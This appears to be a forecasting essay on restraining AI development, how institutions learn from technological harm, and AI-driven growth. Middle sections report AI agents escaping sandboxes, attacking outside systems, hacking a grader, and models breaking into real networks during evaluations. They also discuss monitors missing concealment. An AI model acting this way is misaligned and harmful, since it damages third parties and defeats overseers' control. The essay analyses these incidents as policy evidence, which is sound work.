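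Human germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that the child's descendants can inherit. Dozens of countries forbid using it to start a pregnancy. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Many independent actors seem to have successfully held back from germline editing, but few of them gave up much by doing so. Most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can already avoid it by screening embryos, and nobody knows how to edit the very large number of genes that influence a trait like intelligence. Restraint will be harder to maintain if scientists learn how to edit such traits.

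Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected more examples of restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against group A streptococcus. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. The benefit to the world could have been huge, but most of the deaths are in poorer countries, so a company would have earned much less than the death toll suggests. Geoengineering has a similar problem, because a country that paid to cool the planet would share the benefit with everyone else. Nuclear power offered larger private gains, and only some countries held back. American utilities cancelled many reactors while France built dozens.

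Grace's examples refute the claim that people always build whatever would be valuable. They are weaker evidence about technologies that give a large advantage to whoever builds them first. They also can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has a full list of the technologies that people considered and then dropped.

### How AI compares

The private gain from AI looks very large. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has put its total addressable market, meaning all the revenue it could in theory compete for, at $30 trillion. One per cent of that would be $300 billion. A company preparing to sell shares has an incentive to quote a large number, but even an exaggerated figure attracts investment if investors believe it.

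The strategic gain is less certain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. In the race model, the question is whether e is close to 1. If a country would lose little by finishing six months behind, it has much less reason to take risks.

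Restraint is also harder with AI than it was with the bomb because there are more developers. An agreement has to cover several private companies in the United States as well as their competitors in China. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

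Even so, OpenAI has slowed down alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after another escape. The race model can't represent such pauses, because its teams choose their level of safety once and learn nothing afterwards. But both pauses followed accidents at OpenAI itself, and the company says the September one came at "a real competitive cost", so the pauses don't show that it would hold back for long while others went ahead.

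Software is also hard to inspect. A large data centre is at least as easy to spot as a uranium plant, but from outside it looks the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a more powerful one. In this respect AI resembles biological weapons more than nuclear ones, since the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

Inspectors working inside a company can learn more than those outside it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. The evaluation group METR had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence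 METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Competition therefore creates the need for inspection but also limits what inspectors can share.

### Agreeing on a limit

OpenAI's leaders have changed their position on restraint. In 2023 they thought it would be almost impossible to stop the development of superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build it than give up human control of the future. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company be required to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).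 The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Baruch Plan answered the last two questions in detail and failed largely because of those answers, so it is too early to treat agreement on the general idea as evidence that companies will accept a binding limit.

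In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan's main doubts are about perplexity itself, which describes a model after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that later teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan argues that companies could game the measure and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Similarly, after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted battleships, its signatories began competing to build large cruisers instead.

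Publishing the figures may be risky. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know how close their rivals are take fewer precautions. But that result assumes the teams have no agreement, and companies can hardly agree on a limit without a shared measure of their progress.

American companies face a legal obstacle that governments negotiating over weapons did not. In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani reports that the subscribers argue the companies made an illegal agreement when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down, on the same day he published it. They say slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

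That distinction leaves companies free to hold back alone, which the race model suggests they are least likely to do. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some conversations about safety, while Altman said that the work needn't wait for one. Antitrust law exists because competitors who agree to hold back usually harm their customers, and that concern is plausible here. A pause would protect the leading company's position whatever its motives, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading when its chief executive proposed slowing the race.

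AI only partly meets the conditions for restraint. Many of the people building it say they fear the same harms, and the number of companies at the frontier is still fairly small. But the expected gains are very large and violations are hard to see. The closest precedents are therefore the early years of the atomic bomb and the Soviet biological programme, not germline editing. A forecaster could reasonably expect short pauses after accidents and perhaps some shared rules, but should treat a halt lasting years as less likely. Such a halt would delay the start of the period in the office question, but would probably have less effect on how long firms then took to reorganise.

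### AI systems as actors

In all these cases, only people and their organisations could race, cheat or hold back. Some researchers think AI systems may come to act on goals of their own, which would add a new kind of actor.

The best-known evidence is an incident in the summer of 2026 involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

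If this is the right way to see such systems, they differ from the historical cases in who can violate an agreement. An arms agreement works if every party that could violate it has a reason not to. AI agents with enough access could violate an agreement that every company was trying to keep, for instance by continuing research that their developer had paused. They might also behave differently when they detected an inspector. The race model includes the possibility of a disaster, but the AI's behaviour in it is just a probability that depends on the winner's precautions, so the model can't represent a system that looks for ways around them.

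One argument against treating this as a break is that people still decide how much AI systems can do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people then choose whether to walk through. Jedlička objects that many AI disaster scenarios leave out organised resistance, as if societies would do nothing while losing control. OpenAI's pauses are a small example of people reacting. People can also withdraw the computing power and access to other systems that agents need, at least while they can still detect what the agents are doing.

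Things have also escaped human control before. Germs spread without anyone intending it, and employees and armies have often pursued aims their superiors never approved. But germs can't plan, and a disobedient army is still made up of people who need food and can be bribed, frightened or persuaded. A system that could plan as well as people do and copy itself would combine features that past cases had only separately.

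It is also unclear whether the agents had goals of their own in any deep sense. Trying to hack a grader looks like an attempt to get a high score, which is roughly what their training had rewarded. For a forecast, the question of goals matters less than whether such behaviour becomes more common and harder to stop as AI improves. Forecasters can't learn that from the historical record, but they can still use it to predict how governments and companies will respond.

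For the office question, the effect could go either way. Managers who read about agents attacking outside systems may insist that employees check everything an AI system does, which would remove much of the benefit of handing work over. But firms can also get into a race of their own, each giving AI more access than it thinks wise because it expects competitors to do the same.

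## How institutions respond to new technologies

People have often made dangerous technologies safer by learning from the harm they did. The process has several steps:

harm → someone notices → investigators find the cause → new rules or lawsuits → safer practice

Forecasters who expect society to fix AI's problems as they appear rely on this chain. The chain also matters for the office question, because rules and liability affect how much of an AI system's work firms have to check.

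### Aircraft and medicines

Two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner in service, broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. Comets had returned to service after the first accident, although nobody had found its cause. Engineers then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate repeated flights, until the cabin split. The cause was metal fatigue, and manufacturers designed later airliners to withstand it.

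Airlines also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of such incidents and sharing the lessons across the industry.

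The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett estimates that a passenger's risk of dying fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Accident investigation can't explain all of this improvement, since engines, radar and weather forecasts also improved over the same period. Even in aviation, the response is sometimes too slow. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, American regulators calculated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing corrected the fault. They let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people.

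Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom had severely shortened limbs. Doctors in Germany and Australia identified the drug as the cause in 1961, and the manufacturer withdrew it in Germany that November.

In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. She had that power under a 1938 law, which Congress passed after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. The thalidomide scandal then helped a stronger law pass in October 1962. It required manufacturers to prove that new drugs work, which had little to do with thalidomide's harms. A senator had already been trying to pass a drug bill for other reasons, and it was ready when the public demanded action.

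The 1962 law also led to a review of older drugs. By 1984 the FDA had judged about 1,050 of 3,443 products ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to 16 and blamed the law, though critics think other causes explain part of the fall.

### Leaded petrol

American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly. In October 1924 five workers at a plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some after violent hallucinations. In 1926 a government committee nevertheless found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further research, but for about four decades scientists paid by the industry did most of it.

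Factories became safer for workers, whose injuries were obvious, but the harm to everyone else was much harder to see. Small amounts of lead lower children's intelligence only slightly, and researchers had no unexposed group for comparison because nearly everyone breathed fumes from leaded gasoline. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the lead levels doctors considered normal were far above natural ones.

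The United States began cutting lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to reduce other pollution. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021, which was 97 years after the deaths in New Jersey.

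### Four conditions

These cases suggest that the process works well when people can see the harm, trace it to its cause and survive it, and when institutions respond faster than the technology changes.

Thalidomide's harm was easier to identify than lead's because the deformities it caused were otherwise so rare. Suppose women take a drug in 5,000 pregnancies and it causes a condition in 25 babies. If the condition normally affects one baby in 10,000, doctors would expect at most one or two cases, and 25 would alarm them. If it normally affects one in ten, they would expect about 500 cases, and 525 could easily be due to chance.

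The Comet's investigators benefited because the aircraft stayed the same while they worked. A delay does more damage when use of a technology is growing. Suppose a fault does harm in proportion to use and takes three years to correct. The total harm is equivalent to three years at the initial rate if use is constant, but about 45 years at that rate if use doubles every six months. The correction may also be out of date if developers have replaced the product.

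After each of these disasters, the surviving society could investigate what had happened and change its laws. That would not be possible after an accident that killed everyone or permanently took power away from people.

### The 2026 test incidents

AI companies test how well models can hack by asking them to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during such tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

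Anthropic discovered these break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April, only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. It began the review and stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

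This resembles what NASA's system does for airlines, since one company's report led another to find its own accidents. But the search missed some test runs. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR, and they included a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Many everyday harms from AI are much easier to notice than break-ins. A person who finds a fake sexual image of herself can complain, whereas a break-in can go unnoticed for months even when the intruder makes no effort to hide. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, which is reassuring about those models, but this kind of search is most likely to miss cases where a model did conceal something. One type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would also have missed the most worrying incident,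 because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. In Anthropic's tests, newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Tracing an AI's actions to a cause is in one respect easier than investigating a plane crash in which the pilot died, because investigators can intervene on the AI, in the sense of do(x). Anthropic could restart a model partway through an incident, change the evidence in front of it and see whether it acted differently.

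These experiments helped overturn Anthropic's first explanation. In July, the company had mostly blamed the set-up and the models' belief that they were in a simulation. In September, it reported that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much the same when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This model had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company looked for the origin of that bias in training but found no single cause.

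Harms that affect a whole society are harder to attribute. A letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) warns that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs for young people. If fewer of them find office jobs, AI may be the reason, but so may a weak economy. As with leaded petrol, researchers will struggle to find a comparable group that AI hasn't affected.

AI also changes faster than investigators can work. By September Anthropic had newer models than those involved in the incidents. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This looks like the kind of improvement that followed the Comet crashes, but Anthropic is cautious about inferring how the newer models would behave on real systems, because they did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in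 a simulation.

Since the damage was limited, these incidents were useful warnings. Such warnings can prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures with the same cause come first and somebody finds them. A system that behaved well until it could do irreversible harm would give developers no failures to learn from. Anthropic's checks before release hadn't shown that its models would misbehave this badly, in part because it had never tested them on a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution. It has since added such a test.

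### Laws in Europe and the United States

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before the Act became law in 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that companies can presume they comply if they follow official technical standards. But the bodies writing the standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

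Partly for that reason, legislators amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as sorting job applications will apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, about seven years after the original proposal. Most of the Act's other rules already apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment only delays the problem and that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still excessive. If so, some of the delay is due to the rules themselves rather than the difficulty of keeping up with AI.

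The same amendment banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the ninth prohibited practice, and the ban took effect in December 2026. Legislators could agree on it fairly quickly because anyone can recognise the harm, whereas rules that depend on experts agreeing what a safe system is take longer to write.

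The United States has no comparable federal law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in September, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that none seemed to have enough support. President Trump had called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves.

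The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November's elections. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes proposals from a candidate for Senate majority leader, including mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed later that month (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (Londono, 2026) points out that any law would also have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes in the Senate if every senator votes. In his letter, Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to have at most 56 seats, so they would need at least 11 Republicans.

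Some of the bills would introduce precautions before a disaster happens. One would make large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and another would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. A society needs this approach for harms it might not survive. Drug approval shows that governments can make it work, but the FDA got its powers only after people had died. The history of the 1962 law suggests that today's bills could still matter even if Congress rejects them, because legislators would have them ready to pass after a serious accident.

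The public would probably support stricter rules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought development was too slow. But 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, so politicians may not expect to win many votes by acting. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That suggests the issue does affect elections, although some of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than dangerous AI.

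### Whether people could still make institutions respond

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions protect people partly because they depend on them, and not only because people vote and protest. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and rely on automated police and armed forces. It would then have much less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or content. In this scenario, people gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without AI ever seizing power suddenly.

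Dependence on people is, in Cartwright's terms, a support factor for the whole corrective process:

dependence on people → reason to respond to harm → new rules

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could stop the process just by noticing it. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that profit influencing politics and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. Firms and countries that kept people in charge might lose out to those that didn't.

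Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for leaving out resistance. Their scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process down. As examples of resistance, he cites English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He accepts that these revolts often had little lasting direct effect, but many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may find it easier to organise. Hollywood writers, for instance, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

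He also expects countries to follow different paths, since the European Union has stronger job protection than the United States and China's government controls companies more tightly. That makes a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely. People may also react before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point where the expectation of extremely powerful AI provokes a response strong enough to change how AI develops. The polls and election results of 2026 are consistent with the early stages of such a response, though so far they have not led to any federal law.

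Another of his mechanisms is lock-in, which makes early choices hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and most British trains still run on the width it favoured. Lock-in could work for or against people's influence over AI. A rule that a person must approve certain decisions might last for generations, but a government that had dismissed the staff who could do the work without AI would also find it hard to rebuild that workforce.

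Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance will succeed. He notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves may partly reflect survivorship bias.

His historical examples also come from societies that needed human labour. The writers' strike put pressure on studios because the studios had no good substitute for writers. The historical record has a positivity problem here, because every society in it has depended on human work.

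The nearest cases are probably rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other resources instead of from taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments listen less to their people when they need them less. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was already a democracy when it discovered large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one. But it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work, so it doesn't show whether democratic institutions would last if that dependence ended.

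For now, governments and companies still depend on workers and taxpayers, whose demands are therefore hard to ignore. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people have a better chance of getting protective rules before AI can do most office work than afterwards. The European timetable and a likely American veto leave less time to get them than we would expect from the polls alone.

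## Research feedback and economic growth

How long people have to win such rules also depends on whether AI speeds up its own development. Technology has improved at a fairly steady pace for the past century, which seems to be a reason to expect more of the same. But one mechanism that accounts for this steady pace also explains why growth accelerated for thousands of years beforehand, and it implies that growth could accelerate again:

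more people → more ideas → more output → more people

### People and ideas before the modern era

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this loop with two assumptions. The first is that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population. Ten times as many people therefore produce ten times as many inventions, which everyone can use. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that when better technology raises incomes, the population grows until income per person falls back to its old level.

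Together these assumptions imply that a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The historical record roughly fits this. World population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by about 0.04% a year from then until AD 1, by 0.07% a year up to 1600 and by 2% a year in the 1960s. The prehistoric figures are partly guesswork. Scholars often estimate them by multiplying the inhabited area by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers, so the totals rise whenever people settle new land, even if technology does not change. But Kremer got much the same result using only data from after 200 BC.

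A natural experiment also supports the model. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. Kremer's model implies that the largest region should have advanced fastest because it started with the most people. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120. But five regions is a very small sample, and large regions have other advantages, such as more species to domesticate. The simple model's prediction for population density in the Americas was also too low, at less than a sixth of the estimated figure.

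The last link in the loop then failed, and extra output no longer produced extra people. Technology began to improve faster than the population could grow, so incomes rose, and richer people had fewer children. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had extrapolated the old pattern and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with a population of a little over 8 billion. Their curve fitted centuries of data, but it failed because the arrow from output to population had disappeared from the causal diagram.

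If AI systems can do research, output can buy researchers again, because a company can spend its revenue on chips that run more of them:

more output → more AI researchers → more ideas → more output

A forecaster who uses only the past hundred years as the source leaves out a causal link that the target may have. Earlier centuries had a similar link, but it led to human researchers, who took a generation to raise.

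### The research equation

Most models of this loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

g = δ L^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, L is research effort and δ is a constant that measures how productive that effort is. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers multiplies growth by 2^0.8, or 1.74. The exponent β is positive if ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts growth by 29% unless research effort rises.

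When research effort grows at a constant rate n, the two effects eventually balance and technology grows at a rate of λn/β. With these values, if research effort grows 1% a year, technology grows 1.6% a year. The equation can therefore account for steady modern growth, provided the number of researchers keeps rising.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual next step. If A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and g varies as

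A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The figures below are illustrative and start from growth of 10% a year.

| λ and β | Effect of each doubling of A on growth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | Multiplied by 1.23 | 29 years |
| Equal | No change | 69 years |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | Multiplied by 0.81 | 233 years |

In the first case, the equation makes A infinite after 33 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and argues that even approaching it may be harder than the equation suggests, because each round of the feedback loop takes time. Developers have to build a system before it can help with the next one. If each round takes at least three months, A stays finite at every date, however large the gains become. Growth could still be faster than exponential, for instance if successive systems were 2, 4 and 16 times as good as the ones before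 them.

### What past research implies

The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either exponent alone. When growth is steady, it equals the number of times technology has doubled divided by the number of times research effort has doubled. Growth accelerates in the AI case if the ratio is above 1.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled a little over four times. If chip density doubled every two years for 40 years, it doubled 20 times, or nearly five times for each doubling of research effort. Ideas about chips clearly got harder to find, but that alone doesn't settle whether research feedback would accelerate progress, because progress would have accelerated if the number of researchers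 had risen in proportion to chip density.

The ratio is much lower for the productivity of the whole US economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a figure of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the ratio for the efficiency of AI models and collects earlier estimates for several kinds of software.

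| What improved | Estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.32 | Not given |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the ranges for software include 1, so they are compatible with both acceleration and slowdown. The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Kremer's more general model implies a ratio of 2 for technology as a whole because it compares productivity growth with population growth, and population has grown much more slowly than the number of researchers.

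### Explosive growth and weak links

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output in some year is at least 30% above that of any earlier year. They report that Tom Davidson, who used a similar threshold in 2021, tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI. They themselves put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

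A ratio of 0.32 looks far too low for that, but an economy with AI workers has a second source of feedback, because its output can buy more machines and workers as well as more research. If it doubles all three, output doubles even without new ideas. The extra research eventually multiplies technology by 2^0.32, or 1.25, so output rises 2.5-fold and can pay for more than another doubling. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, this works as long as doubling the physical inputs alone raises output by at least 60%. Shortages of land or energy could keep the increase below that.

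Growth also depends on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could add AI workers fast enough for explosive growth, even without new technology. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices.

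Charles Jones expects growth to accelerate much more slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that large gains will come only after AI has taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that limit everything else. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his comparison with computers. An ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive.

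Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for this. If machines do a share s of the economy's work in unlimited amounts, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If AI did all work that needs only a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by about 19%.

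Erdil and Besiroglu use similar mathematics to reach a much larger number. With σ at 0.5, they calculate that automating 90% of tasks would multiply output by 100, while the formula above gives only 10. The extra factor of 10 comes from moving the people and machines freed by automation into the remaining tasks. The same reallocation in the computer-work example raises the gain from 19% to 78%. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether, and how quickly, workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to electrician.

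Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth in a draft whose figures they call preliminary. When they fit the model to automation across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is nearly 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The choice between computers and business in general as the source of evidence matters more here than any detail of the model. Bayesian Investor reports in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that the fast-case estimate for 2040 later rose to 13%, but he expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

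The slow case also depends on a shaky measurement of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti made by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. They estimated that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but this minimum fell to 0.1 when they halved the measured rate of automation. In the slow case, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not AI eventually automates everything, so even decades of modest growth wouldn't show that the weak links were permanent.

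*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks from weak links, if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. The same can happen in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, so the disagreement is mostly about how fast automation spreads.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can replace computing power. They looked at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, labour and computing are probably good substitutes, and a large increase in AI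 labour could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

Whitfill and Wu's basic model finds an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing of 2.58, which means that more researchers can make up for limited computing. Their other model counts only experiments close in size to a company's largest AI models. Those models grew so quickly that a near-full-size experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. On this measure the elasticity is about zero, so if only 50 such experiments can be run a year, a million AI researchers achieve no more than the number needed to run those 50. Software progress alone could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

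The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The second model is especially sensitive to this assumption, because there it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

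Tadepalli sets experiments aside and asks what AI needs to replace human labour in research. The simple equation treats quantity as a substitute for quality, so it implies that enough first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much work a chip can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. If capability grows too slowly, the remaining human tasks hold back research. AI also needs enough new efficiency to avoid spreading the same computing power over more and more tasks.

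Capability and efficiency each have their own return, and both returns must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs across published ranges. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the bottleneck in experiments.

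Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a different method and reach a somewhat less explosive estimate. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

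### Numbers from human research

Nearly all of these estimates describe research done by people, and AI could change each of them, along with parameters that other economic models treat as fixed. Human researchers duplicate work partly because they don't know what others are trying. AI systems could share every result at once, which would raise λ, but thousands of copies of one model might produce the same ideas, which would lower it. Ideas may get harder to find partly because each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute. An AI system doesn't have to start from nothing each time, so β might fall, although that wouldn't help if the easy discoveries have run out.

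The estimates for AI software may also overstate researchers' contribution, because computing power increased along with the number of researchers, and some of the progress may have come from larger experiments. If so, the same researchers with a fixed supply of chips would make less progress than the table implies.

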